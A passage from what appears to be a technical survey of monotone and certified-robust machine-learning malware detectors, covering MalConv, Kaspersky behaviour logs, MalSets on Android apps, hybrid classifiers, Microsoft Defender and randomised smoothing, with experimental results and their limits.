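How much this helps depends on how vulnerable the unconstrained network is, which varies widely. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested attacks on a newly trained MalConv, using 1,000 malicious files that it detected. Appending random bytes never worked, and appending bytes from harmless programs worked for at most 1% of files. A white-box attack succeeded for 2.6% of files with 1 kilobyte of padding and for 16.8% with 10 kilobytes. Those attacks were small and ran for only 20 steps, whereas Fleshman and colleagues let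 the added section grow until the evasion rate stopped changing. The gap is still too large to treat the 95.4% as typical of every MalConv.

### Why 0.6% of files still escaped

The theorem predicts an evasion rate of zero, and Fleshman and colleagues traced the exceptions to padding. Their MalConv always reads 2.1 million positions and fills the unused ones with an end-of-file symbol. Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average than harmless ones and therefore had more padding, so the network learned to treat the symbol as weak evidence that a file is malicious.

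When an attacker appends bytes to a file, they replace padding symbols that had made the network's input more suspicious, so adding content can lower the file's score. The files that escaped detection were small and had scored only just high enough to be detected, and the added section made up half of each modified file. They also escaped when Fleshman and colleagues filled the section with random bytes, so the carefully chosen content was not the cause.

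In the terms of Gimenez and colleagues, the classifier was monotone but the feature extraction was not.

Max pooling makes the mechanism less clear. After the attack, a small file still has thousands of windows full of padding, and one is enough to keep each filter's maximum at the level padding produces. The lost evidence was therefore probably in the window where the file's last bytes met the first padding symbols, or in the header that changed when the section was added. The experiment with random bytes does not distinguish between these explanations.

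Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the embedding of the padding symbol at zero. If the embedding and filter weights are also non-negative, and the network sets negative filter outputs to zero, padding is the least suspicious content possible, so replacing it with anything else cannot lower a filter's output. The constraints on the earlier layers are therefore useful here, although they serve no purpose for complete new windows. Fixing the padding embedding would not help if the header was the cause.

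Another option is to avoid most of the padding. Huang and colleagues point out that MalConv can in principle read files of any length, and that they cut files off at 2 megabytes only to make training efficient. A version that pools over just the windows containing part of the file would need padding only to fill the last window.

### Behaviour logs at Kaspersky

A log of a program's behaviour suits a monotone model better than a file does, because the log only grows. Each line records an event, such as writing to a file, and its arguments, such as the file's name. In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) used such logs at the antivirus company Kaspersky to classify programs while they run. The detector computes a new score after every line and stops the program as soon as the score reaches the threshold.

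An ordinary classifier is a poor fit for this task because its score can rise and fall as the log grows. Training it on incomplete logs does not easily solve this. Malware may behave harmlessly for a long time before it attacks, so the early part of its log has no clear label.

Chistyakov and colleagues therefore went through an existing model and made each step monotone:

| Step | Unconstrained model | Monotone model |
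|---|---|---|
| Link each type of event to the arguments it occurs with | already monotone | unchanged |
| Extract patterns from these links | selected groups of linked events and arguments | any set of event types, with all the arguments they share |
| Convert each pattern into 300 numbers | weights of either sign | absolute values of the weights |
| Combine the patterns | minimum, maximum and average | maximum only |
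| Compute the score | ordinary neural network | non-negative or min-max network |

For example, if a program reads and then writes "report.doc", the events "read" and "write" form a pattern with that file name as a shared argument. If the program later reads and writes "photo.jpg", the pattern gains that name as a second argument and keeps the first. Extra events in between don't matter because the links, unlike the call sequences that Incer and colleagues dropped, don't record order.

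The researchers trained the models on 2.9 million logs from Kaspersky's sandbox and tested them on 1.2 million others. They measured the area under the ROC curve for complete logs, and then for real-time use, where a log's score is the highest score of any of its prefixes (the log up to some line). This is the right measure for a detector that stops a program the first time its score reaches the threshold.

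| Model | Complete logs | Every prefix judged |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Monotone, linear | 0.9874 | 0.9874 |
| Monotone, four hidden layers | 0.9921 | 0.9921 |
| Monotone, min-max | 0.9938 | 0.9938 |

A monotone model has the same result in both columns because its score is always highest at the end of the log. The unconstrained model was nearly perfect on complete logs but little better than chance in real time. Chistyakov and colleagues attribute the drop to its reliance on evidence that a program is benign. A harmless program may look suspicious until that evidence appears in the log, and by then the detector would have stopped it.

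The researchers measured the 0.511 on only 1,000 randomly chosen logs because scoring every prefix takes so long. A sample of that size leaves an uncertainty of a few hundredths, far too little to explain the gap to 0.99. However, the comparison favours the monotone models because the unconstrained model was trained only to judge complete logs.

The drop in performance on complete logs is larger than it looks from the figures. The unconstrained model ranks a harmless log above a malicious one in about 2 of every million pairs, while the best monotone model does so in about 6,200 per million. The study doesn't give detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, so it's unclear how many more false alarms a user would see.

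The monotone scores were also easy to interpret, because each rise corresponded to particular lines in the log. The score for a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency jumped when the program set itself to start automatically and when it saved the address of a mining server. A ransomware program crossed the threshold after about 350 events, when it had encrypted only some of the files, so stopping it there would have saved the rest.

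However, once a suspicious event raises a program's score, later events can't lower it. A harmless program that runs for weeks has many more chances to reach the threshold than one that runs briefly in a sandbox, so false alarms may be more common on users' machines than in this test.

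## Keeping the strongest evidence: max pooling over sets of features

Max pooling can also combine ordinary static features, such as the permissions and function calls of an Android app. MalSets, which Herzog and colleagues introduced in 2026, turns each feature into a vector and keeps the largest value in each position. Only the last step, which computes the score, has to be constrained to be monotone, so adding features cannot hide an app that MalSets detects. In tests, MalSets had a much higher F1 score than earlier monotone detectors, but a lower one than the same design without this constraint.

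### How a sum loses evidence

Herzog and colleagues started from DeepDrebin, a network of the kind that Grosse and colleagues attacked. Its input x has a 1 for every listed feature that the app has and a 0 for every other. The first layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W, which has one column for each feature. Since x contains only zeros and ones,

Wx = the sum of the columns for the features present

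Each of the layer's 200 units therefore adds up one number per feature, and only then applies a bias and ReLU.

Added features can cancel malicious evidence inside such a sum. Suppose a unit that raises the malware score receives +0.9 from the permission to send text messages and +0.6 from reading the phone's identification number. An attacker adds a map component worth −1.0 and a settings screen worth −0.7. The sum falls from 1.5 to −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0, so this unit no longer passes any evidence of the suspicious features to the later layers.

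Added features can also outweigh evidence without changing it. If another unit lowers the malware score and each harmless component raises that unit's value by 0.3, ten components raise it by 3.0, and the attacker can add more.

Both effects appeared when Herzog and colleagues ran a white-box attack on DeepDrebin. On average, units that tend to raise the score were active in 28% of apps before the attack and 13% afterwards, while units that tend to lower it went from 18% to 29%.

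### From feature names to a score

*Deep Sets* (2017) describes a general design for inputs that are sets. One network processes each element separately, a sum or a maximum combines the results, and a second network computes the output. DeepDrebin is a model of this kind that uses a sum. MalSets uses a maximum and has four steps:

1. **Encode.** A text encoder from OpenAI converts the name of each feature into 3,072 numbers. It accepts any text, so the detector needs no fixed list of features.
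2. **Transform.** A small network turns those numbers into 200 non-negative values, called channels. Its weights can have either sign.
3. **Pool.** For each channel, the detector keeps the largest value that any feature produces.
4. **Score.** A linear head multiplies the 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds a bias.

The next table shows the last two steps for an app with three features, using invented values and only three channels. The attacker then adds a fourth feature.

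| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for permission to send text messages | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reads the phone's identification number | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Contacts a web address | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Largest value, original app | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Added component for showing maps | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Largest value after the addition | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Suppose the head has weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 and a bias of −2, and flags scores of 0 or more. The original app scores 1.8 + 0.7 + 0.1 − 2 = 0.6. The map component changes only the third channel, which raises the score to 0.9. Averaging would have lowered the first channel from 0.47 to 0.35, because it divides by the number of features.

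Max pooling alone does not prevent these attacks. If the third weight were −1.5, the original app would score 0.2 and the modified one −0.7, so the attack would succeed even though the first two channels still hold all the malicious evidence.

### Why only the head needs a constraint

Let S be the app's features before the attack and T its features afterwards, and write rⱼ(S) for the largest value of channel j over the features in S. As with MalConv's windows, additions only give each maximum more candidates, so rⱼ(T) ≥ rⱼ(S) for every channel. The score therefore changes by

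w₁(r₁(T) − r₁(S)) + … + w₂₀₀(r₂₀₀(T) − r₂₀₀(S))

Every difference is zero or more and so is every weight, so the score cannot fall.

The proof requires only that a feature's values stay the same when other features are added, however the encoder and the small network compute them. They do stay the same, because they depend only on that feature's name. DeepDrebin mixes the features in its first layer, so the white-box attack still evaded it in every case when only its output layer was non-negative. A set also has no positions, so adding a feature shifts nothing, whereas inserting bytes into a file that MalConv reads does. MalSets skips empty feature categories, so there is no padding for an addition to replace.

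Letting features influence one another before pooling can break the guarantee. In *Monotone and Separable Set Functions*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2025) prove that a Set Transformer is not monotone. Its attention recalculates each element's vector from all the others, so adding an element changes the vectors of the existing ones.

Herzog and colleagues also prove that a classifier that sums non-negative vectors is monotone if the function it applies to the sum is monotone. MalSets would therefore keep its guarantee with a sum, since its channels are never negative. But with a sum, many slightly suspicious features can add up to a high score for a large harmless app. The apps in the experiment had a median of 199 features, and one had 36,265. Replacing the maximum with a sum lowered the F1 score from 38.4% to 36.3%.

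### What a linear head can represent

Pooling also allows the linear head to represent rules that a linear model on the original features cannot. One example is the earlier rule that flags programs that record keystrokes and open connections, or that encrypt documents and delete backups. A program satisfies this rule exactly when it has at least one feature from each of these pairs:

- records keystrokes, encrypts documents
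- records keystrokes, deletes backups
- opens connections, encrypts documents
- opens connections, deletes backups

A classifier can give each pair a channel that is 1 if the program has either feature, and flag programs whose channels add up to 4. A program that records keystrokes and opens connections reaches 4, while one that records keystrokes and encrypts documents reaches 3. Any monotone rule on a fixed list of yes-or-no features can be written in a similar form, although it may need far more than 200 channels.

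The scores are more restricted than the rules. Alexanderian (2025), in *A brief note on submodular optimization*, proves that a sum of maxima over non-negative values has diminishing returns, which means an element never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. In MalSets, a suspicious feature therefore cannot raise the score more when another suspicious feature is present. This restriction doesn't seem to matter much in practice. Herzog and colleagues tried three more flexible monotone heads, including a min-max network, and these heads had F1 scores between 36.4% and 38.5%.

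### Four years of Android apps

The experiment used 224,965 apps from Hypercube, a dataset that Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) designed in *Beyond the TESSERACT* to avoid inflated results. The apps all come from Google Play and are listed with their upload dates. An app counts as malware if at least two of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flag it, and about one in ten apps meets this threshold.

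These choices make the task harder. Chow and colleagues found that one detector had an F1 score of 81% when harmless and malicious apps both came from Google Play. When the malicious apps came from other markets, the score rose to 94%, because the detector could partly learn to recognise the market. In another test, they lowered the number of engines required to label an app as malware from 15 to 2. The same detector's F1 score, averaged over time, fell from 84% to 77%, because the higher threshold had left out malware that is hard to recognise.

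Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021, tuned its settings on the first half of 2022 and tested it on the following 30 months. Every month, the detector received the correct labels for 400 new apps, usually those it was least certain about, and trained again. This imitates a company whose analysts can inspect only a few apps by hand. They compared their models with twelve existing detectors.

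They also ran five attacks, each of which could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. One attacker inserted random pieces, and another did the same but knew which features the detector used. Two others, EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero, queried the detector. EvadeDroid kept a random piece only if it lowered the score, while AdvDroidZero used the scores to guide its search and could also edit the manifest. The fifth, a white-box attacker, always inserted the piece that lowered the score most.

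The researchers added the features that each piece of code was known to bring, without building the modified apps. No attack in the test could therefore remove a feature, even by accident. The evasion rates below do not measure the success of attackers who rename or hide what an app contains.

| Detector | F1 without an attack | White-box evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling, unconstrained head | 48.1% | 96.5% |
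| **MalSets** | 38.4% | 0% |
| DRMD, the best existing detector | 43.6% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 38.1% | 100% |
| Monotone LightGBM | 23.9% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin without negative weights | 13.1% | 0% |
| Linear model | 30.5% | 100% |
| Linear model without negative weights | 23.6% | 0% |

MalSets is by far the best monotone detector in the table and roughly matches unconstrained LightGBM. Only two of the twelve existing detectors had a higher F1 score without an attack. Herzog and colleagues argue that MalSets also loses the least performance in exchange for its guarantee, because the constraint lowers its F1 score by 20%, compared with 23% for the linear model, 37% for LightGBM and 65% for DeepDrebin. In percentage points, however, the linear model lost less than MalSets (6.9 against 9.7).

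Part of MalSets' lead over monotone LightGBM may come from its training, which gave malicious apps extra weight to make up for their rarity. LightGBM's training did not. When MalSets was trained with DeepDrebin's method instead, its F1 score on the tuning months fell from 76.9% to 65.8%.

### Why all the scores are low

An F1 score of 38.4% is poor for a detector in daily use. If precision and recall were equal, MalSets would find 384 of 1,000 malicious apps and wrongly flag 616 of 9,000 harmless ones.

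Most of the problem comes from changes in the apps over time. The 76.9% in the first half of 2022 is twice the average for the following 30 months. Tuning also used data from that first half-year, which raises the figure somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested other detectors on Hypercube and three older Android datasets. The monthly F1 score fell sharply on Hypercube, slightly on one older dataset and not at all on the other two.

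Monotonicity also seems to lower the score more as the apps change. In the first half of 2022, the unconstrained version scored 79.3%, 2.4 points more than MalSets, but over the test period the gap was 9.7 points. MalSets has been tested only on Hypercube, so the gap could be much smaller on a more stable collection of apps.

### The effect of the vocabulary

The twelve existing detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features selected from the training data. The list covered a median of only 28% of an app's features in the training year and 27% in the test period. Because coverage was already this low in the training year, most of the loss came from shortening the list, not from new feature names, even though 85% of the distinct names in the test period were new.

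Herzog and colleagues tested the text encoder and the larger vocabulary separately:

| Model | F1, unconstrained head | F1, non-negative head |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling, 10,000 features, no text encoder | 45.7% | 36.9% |
| Max pooling, 10,000 features, text encoder | 42.9% | 35.0% |
| Max pooling, all features, text encoder | 48.1% | 38.4% |
| Sum, all features, text encoder | 37.8% | 36.3% |

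On the same 10,000 features, the text encoder made detection slightly worse. It helps by letting the detector use every feature. The encoder doesn't need to be a learned model either. A simple method that converts short runs of characters into 128 numbers gave an F1 score of 49.1% with an unconstrained head. This result also removes a possible objection that OpenAI, which released its encoder in 2024, might have trained it on text about malware from the test period.

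With a short list, a harmless app is also more likely to have all the listed features of a malicious one. A monotone detector then cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. According to Herzog and colleagues, this affects 32% of malware when the list has 10,000 features, 14% when it has 100,000 and 3% when it includes every feature.

They don't define these shares formally, but they presumably mean the share of malicious apps whose visible features all occur together in at least one harmless app in the dataset. They describe transplanting all of a malicious app's features into a harmless one, but that cannot be what they counted, because the resulting app would score at least as high as the malicious app, whichever malware was used.

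On that reading, 3% is a minimum for MalSets. The detector reduces each app to 200 numbers, and Sarangi and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many possible elements, no fixed-length vector can exactly preserve which sets contain which others. A harmless app can therefore exceed a malicious app on all 200 numbers without having all of the malicious app's features, and MalSets must then give the harmless app at least as high a score.

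The share is also a poor guide to performance. Using all the features instead of 100,000 reduced the share from 14% to 3%, but the F1 score of the monotone model with a text encoder barely changed, from 38.6% to 38.4%. A name that occurs in only one malicious app distinguishes that app from every harmless one, but may help little in detecting other malicious apps.

Max pooling over a fixed list of 100,000 features, without a text encoder, had the highest F1 score of any monotone detector in the study, at 40.5%. With the same list, monotone LightGBM improved from 23.9% to 28.2%, still 12 points behind, while the non-negative linear model got worse. The advantage of max pooling over the other monotone models therefore does not depend on the open vocabulary. MalSets was better than the fixed-list max-pooling model at flagging which of its decisions were likely to be wrong, which helps when analysts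 can check only a few apps.

### When attacked apps enter the training data

In the attacks described so far, the modified apps never reached the analysts. Under those conditions, the white-box attack reduced the F1 score of the unconstrained max-pooling model from 48.1% to 2.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

Herzog and colleagues then let the white-box attacker modify every malicious app from January 2022 onwards and included the modified apps in the monthly labelling. The unconstrained model recovered to 36.7%, and its evasion rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5%. If an attacker stops modifying an app as soon as it gets past the detector, the app's score is still close to the threshold. The detector is least certain about such apps, so analysts are likely to label them and the next model can learn from them.

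A more careful attacker kept adding code until the detector classified the app as harmless with high confidence. The unconstrained model's F1 score then fell to 30.3%, while MalSets again stayed at 38.4%. MalSets led by 1.7 points against the first attacker, which is within the variation between training runs, and by 8.1 points against the second. Without an attack, it trailed by 9.7 points. For an operator who relabels apps every month, the guarantee is useful mainly if many attackers adapt and take care to avoid the analysts' attention.

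Monthly retraining also gives attackers regular opportunities to poison the training data, which the study did not test.

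## What the guarantee costs in detection

A monotone detector cannot treat a feature's presence as evidence that an input is benign, and it usually has to exclude features whose values an attacker can lower. Both restrictions reduce detection. Incer and colleagues measured the combined loss, which they called the cost of security, on Windows malware.

### The loss on five dates

The researchers worked with 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned 5.7 million times between 2011 and 2014. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained two XGBoost classifiers on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. The unconstrained classifier used all of the roughly 200,000 features, and the monotone one used the 100,000 or so that remained after the audit.

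The training labels were based only on what the antivirus products had reported by the chosen date, but the test labels also used later scans. The test could therefore include malware that those products had not recognised by then.

Both classifiers aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the detection rate, with the actual false positive rate in brackets.

| Training data up to | Unconstrained | Monotone | Loss in points |
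|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 68.1% (0.92%) | 57.1% (1.02%) | 11 |
| July 2013 | 85.0% (0.81%) | 76.8% (0.78%) | 8 |
| November 2013 | 73.7% (0.91%) | 61.6% (1.10%) | 12 |
| February 2014 | 69.3% (1.05%) | 56.7% (0.99%) | 13 |
| June 2014 | 76.9% (0.90%) | 57.2% (1.08%) | 20 |
| Average | 74.6% (0.9%) | 61.9% (1.0%) | 13 |

On average, the monotone classifier missed 38.1% of the malware, about 1.5 times the 25.4% that the unconstrained one missed. Detection fell by about 13 percentage points, which is 17% of the unconstrained detection rate. The 17% is the figure to compare with the relative losses that Herzog and colleagues report, although they measure losses in F1 score.

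About half of the test scans were of malware, but most files on an ordinary computer are harmless. If a company scanned a million harmless files and 10,000 malicious ones, the monotone classifier would find about 6,200 of the malicious files and raise 10,000 false alarms.

Many operators would want a stricter threshold, but detection then falls quickly. On the November 2013 data, the monotone classifier detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.92%, but only 37% at 0.24%. At about 0.33%, it detected 46% and the unconstrained classifier detected 59%, still a gap of about 13 points.

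Keeping a model up to date can matter more than leaving it unconstrained. On the June 2014 test, the unconstrained classifier from November 2013 detected 47% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.33%. The newly trained monotone classifier detected 57% at 1.08%.

The absolute detection rates may be too high because some test programs may also have appeared in the training data. VirusTotal had scanned each program about five times on average, and Incer and colleagues don't mention removing these repeats from the test data. In another experiment, where they randomly split programs instead of scans, the monotone classifier detected only about 50% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, though it also had less training data. Repeated programs would probably help both classifiers, so their effect on the gap between them is unclear.

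### Dropped features or the constraint?

The monotone classifier was constrained and also used only about half of the features, so the 13-point loss combines the effects of both. Testing an unconstrained classifier on the reduced features would have separated the two effects, but Incer and colleagues did not report such a test.

The results of Gimenez and colleagues, for boosted trees on other Windows programs, give a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from removing features and how much from the monotone constraint. Keeping only the EMBER features that no example attack had lowered reduced the area under the ROC curve by about 4 points, and adding the constraint reduced it by another 7. With their 40 hand-picked features, the same two steps reduced it by about 5 and 16 points. The constraint therefore caused about two thirds of the total loss with the EMBER features and three quarters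 with the hand-picked ones. These proportions could easily differ for Incer and colleagues' features, and for detection at a low false positive rate.

Other studies have compared constrained and unconstrained models on the same features. In *DRSM*, for example, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained MalConv with and without non-negative weights. They describe the constraint as covering only the last layer, so their version may not be fully monotone. The next table lists such comparisons, starting with the result of Incer and colleagues.

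| Comparison | Metric | Unconstrained | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, boosted trees, fewer features in the monotone model | Detection rate at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, byte sequences | Detection rate | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Saha and colleagues, MalConv | Accuracy | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| Gimenez and colleagues, boosted trees on selected features | Area under the ROC curve | 93.8% | 86.7% |
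| Herzog and colleagues, LightGBM | F1 score | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Herzog and colleagues, max pooling | F1 score | 48.1% | 38.4% |
| Kouzemtchenko, Android network | False positive rate with 6.3% of malware missed | 0.21% | 0.75% |
| Chen and colleagues, spam accounts, 6 of 15 features constrained | Detection rate at 2.3% and 2.7% false positives | 87.0% | 86.7% |

The sizes of the drops are hard to compare across rows because the metrics and datasets differ. But the constraint made performance worse in every comparison between models with the same features, so dropped features are unlikely to explain the whole loss that Incer and colleagues found. The spam-account classifier lost very little, probably because it could still use most of its features in either direction.

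When the guarantee causes more false alarms, as in Kouzemtchenko's experiment and the earlier two-feature example, an operator who cannot accept them has to raise the threshold and miss more malware.

### Flagging a file if either model does

An operator can also run both kinds of model. Incer and colleagues tested a hybrid that flags a file if either a monotone or an unconstrained classifier flags it. If the monotone classifier detects a malicious file, the hybrid will still flag that file no matter what an attacker adds to it. Files that only the unconstrained classifier detects have no such protection.

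The hybrid also inherits the false alarms of both halves. Let M be the set of harmless files that the monotone half flags and U the set that the unconstrained half flags. The number of false alarms is

|M ∪ U| = |M| + |U| − |M ∩ U| ≤ |M| + |U|

because a file in both sets causes only one alarm. Dividing by the number of harmless files shows that the hybrid's false positive rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates. An operator who can tolerate 1% can therefore set each half to 0.5% without measuring how much their errors overlap.

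In one of the hybrids for November 2013, the two halves had these results:

| | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone half | 55.85% | 0.56% |
| Unconstrained half | 69.36% | 0.79% |
| Hybrid | 72.87% | 1.10% |

The two halves had false positive rates of 0.56% and 0.79%, so the combined rate could be at most 1.35%. The actual rate was 1.10%, or 11,000 false alarms per million harmless files. Both halves therefore flagged the same 0.25% of harmless files.

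The same calculation for malware shows that both halves detected 55.85% + 69.36% − 72.87% = 52.34% of it. The monotone half alone detected another 3.51%, and the unconstrained half alone detected 17.02%. An attacker who can add any number of features can evade detection on at most that 17.02%, so the guaranteed detection rate is 55.85%.

The hybrid is worthwhile even if only a few attackers adapt. Suppose that a share q of malware authors add features, and that this always defeats an unconstrained classifier. The unconstrained classifier on its own detected 73.70% of malware in November 2013, so its detection rate would fall to 73.70% × (1 − q). The hybrid's rate would be 72.87% − 17.02% × q, which is higher once q exceeds about 1.5%. The hybrid's false positive rate is also slightly higher, at 1.10% against 0.91%.

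The amount of detection that is guaranteed depends on how the operator divides the false alarms between the two halves. Another hybrid had the same total false positive rate of 1.10%, but allowed 0.92% for the monotone half and 0.34% for the unconstrained half. It detected 70.24% of malware and guaranteed detection of 61.99%. Under the same assumptions, this hybrid detects more than the first if over 30% of malware authors adapt. The test contained only about 16,500 harmless files, so a rate of 1.10% corresponds to roughly 180 false alarms, and small differences between settings may be due to chance.

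Incer and colleagues also tested hybrids on all five dates, with false positive rates of about 0.5% for the monotone half and 1% in total. The hybrids guaranteed detection of 56.0% of malware on average. When nobody attacked, they detected 75.2%, compared with 74.6% for the unconstrained classifier. This small lead depends on March 2013, when the hybrid was 10 points ahead for reasons that the paper does not explain. On the other four dates, it was about 2 points behind on average.

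### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft described a similar combination in a 2019 blog post about its Defender antivirus. The company deployed its first monotone logistic regression models in late 2018, inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues. By the time of the post, it was running three monotone classifiers alongside its unconstrained ones. One of the three monotone classifiers was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

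The user's computer sends a description of each file to Microsoft's servers, where the models score it. Microsoft can therefore watch any attacker who tests a file against them. The post's main example is LockerGoga, ransomware from early 2019 that carried a valid digital signature. An ordinary classifier may treat such a signature as evidence that a file is benign, but the monotone models ignore it.

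The figure of 200,000 devices shows that the monotone model was useful, but it does not measure how often attackers had added content to get past the other models. Two differently trained models tend to catch different files even without an attack, as the 3.51% in the hybrid example shows. Microsoft also found that the monotone models detected less malware overall than the unconstrained baseline, so it did not replace the baseline with them.

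It is also unclear how much of the guarantee applies to the whole product. Microsoft combines its classifiers in a stacked ensemble, where another model makes the decision from their outputs. The guarantee still holds if a high monotone score is enough to block a file whatever the other models' scores. If it isn't, an attacker may be able to lower those other scores until the ensemble allows the file. Microsoft may have changed this arrangement since 2019.

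### Certificates for a limited number of edits

Randomised smoothing certifies robustness to a limited amount of change of any kind, but not to unlimited additions. In some tests it reduces accuracy less than monotonicity does.

The byte limit of *RS-Del*, the method of Huang and colleagues, follows from how it makes its copies. Suppose it deletes each byte of a file with probability p, and an attacker overwrites r bytes. Each copy then loses all the overwritten bytes with probability pʳ, leaving the same bytes as the original file would have left. The attack can therefore change the votes of at most a fraction 1 − pʳ of the copies.

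If p is 99.5% and every copy of the original counts as malicious, at least 0.995ʳ of the votes stay "malicious". This fraction falls below half when r reaches 139 bytes, which is why the maximum given earlier is 138. Huang and colleagues prove the same bound for any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

On their first dataset, smoothing at this level lowered MalConv's accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.5%, the share of malware the detector missed rose from 1.8% to 6.8%. On the second dataset, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% when the typical certificate was only 22 bytes, and to 86.9% when it was 68 bytes.

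The vote can use a threshold other than a simple majority. If 5% of the copies are enough to flag a file, the median certificate for malware grows from 137 to 578 bytes, while the one for harmless files shrinks from 137 to 10. The underlying network then needs a stricter threshold to keep false positives at 0.5%, but the detection rate hardly changes. This suits a malware detector, since attackers seldom want to make harmless files look malicious.

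Even the larger certificates are too small for most known attacks. Two of the published attacks that Huang and colleagues examined typically make fewer than 128 edits, all in the file's header. Others change between tens of kilobytes and several megabytes. Smoothing still made four of the six tested attacks less successful, but this result is only experimental beyond the certified radius.

Certification also takes far more computation than a single prediction. With a deletion probability of 95%, certifying 13,904 test files took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, while the unprotected network took five minutes to classify all of them. The researchers had not optimised the code, but even optimised code would have to classify thousands of copies of each file, whereas a monotone classifier scores each file once.

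Saha and colleagues certify much larger changes, if the changes all fall within one continuous block. *DRSM* divides MalConv's 2-megabyte input into equal windows, classifies each window separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malware. A block no longer than a window can overlap at most two windows, so it can change at most two votes. With eight windows, a malicious file is certified if at least six windows are classified as malicious, because losing two votes still leaves a tie.

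| Number of windows | Largest block covered | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | about 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 16 | about 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 24 | about 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

Certified accuracy is the share of all test files that the detector classifies correctly and with a certificate. Using more windows raises it, but each certificate then covers a smaller block. Accuracy without an attack falls because a small window is less likely to contain enough evidence for a reliable vote. Unconstrained MalConv was 98.6% accurate on the same data.

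Certified accuracy can also differ greatly between malicious and harmless files. With four windows, for example, a harmless file can never have a certificate, because changing two of its four votes always produces at least a tie. The 12.2% is therefore all malware.

Overwriting a block of existing bytes, or of the padding after a short file, leaves everything else in place. Inserting bytes in the middle moves all the later ones, which can change many windows at once, so the two-window argument no longer applies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a vote over chunks of a file and offers certificates against both inserted content and overwritten blocks, for three networks that read raw bytes.

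The 2026 detector of Giri and colleagues appears to lose no accuracy, scoring 99.81% on unmodified files compared with 99.75% for an unsmoothed classifier. But its certified distances in EMBER's feature space reach only about 0.3, and their validity is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. The study also does not report a certified accuracy.

The study's attack experiment gives little additional support. Giri and colleagues modified malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing its behaviour. The unsmoothed classifier still detected 99.80% of the modified files, which left almost no room for smoothing to improve detection. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers also added noise directly to the feature vectors. With 10% noise, the unsmoothed classifier detected 94.77% and the smoothed one 99.86%. However, the smoothed classifier had trained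 on similar noise, and such vectors may not correspond to any working program.

### What each defence buys

The next table compares the scope of the guarantees. Incer and colleagues report detection rates, while the smoothing studies report accuracy over malicious and harmless files, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Changes covered | Result without an attack | Certified result |
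|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone trees | Any number of additions that lower no feature | 61.9% detection | 61.9% detection |
| Hybrid, November 2013 | Same, for files that the monotone half detects | 72.9% detection | 55.9% detection |
| *RS-Del* | Up to 128 byte edits of any kind | 96.5% accuracy | 91% accuracy |
| *DRSM* with eight windows | One altered block of up to about 256 KB | 97.8% accuracy | 40.9% accuracy |
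| Smoothed EMBER features | Feature-space distance up to about 0.3, if the formula holds | 99.8% accuracy | not reported |
| Adversarial training | None | varies | none |

Without an attack, the monotone models look weakest, but they faced a harder test. Incer and colleagues tested on files newer than their training data, whereas Huang and colleagues split their data at random, which usually makes detection easier. It is therefore uncertain how much accuracy a smoothed detector would lose on newer malware.

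A megabyte of appended content exceeds the limit of every smoothing certificate in the table. A small edit that removes an essential feature may evade a monotone detector but still fall within *RS-Del*'s certificate.

Adversarial training can protect against large changes too, but only to the extent that they resemble the training examples. It can also reduce detection of unmodified malware. Saha and colleagues cite experiments by Lucas and colleagues in which training on one kind of attack lowered the detection rate to between 84.4% and 90.1%. However, the random forest of Gimenez and colleagues had a slightly larger area under the ROC curve after such training. An operator who expects only familiar attacks might reasonably prefer that forest to a monotone model, but the forest has no guaranteed minimum performance against new attacks.

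## PDF malware: insertion is certified, deletion is not

Monotonicity protects against an attacker who only adds features. Deletion is also a realistic threat with PDF files, because PDF readers tolerate missing parts. Many of them run a script even if the field that gives the script's length is missing, and some malware authors delete that field to evade detection. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the same detectors against both insertion and deletion. Their monotone models resisted every insertion but had almost no certified resistance to deletion.

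### Files as sets of paths

A PDF file consists of objects such as numbers, pieces of text, lists and dictionaries. A dictionary has named entries, and each entry contains another object or a reference to one elsewhere in the file. A PDF reader starts from the root dictionary. That dictionary's "Pages" entry leads to the pages, and its "OpenAction" entry specifies what the reader does when the file is opened. Most PDF malware relies on JavaScript, and OpenAction is one of the places that can start it.

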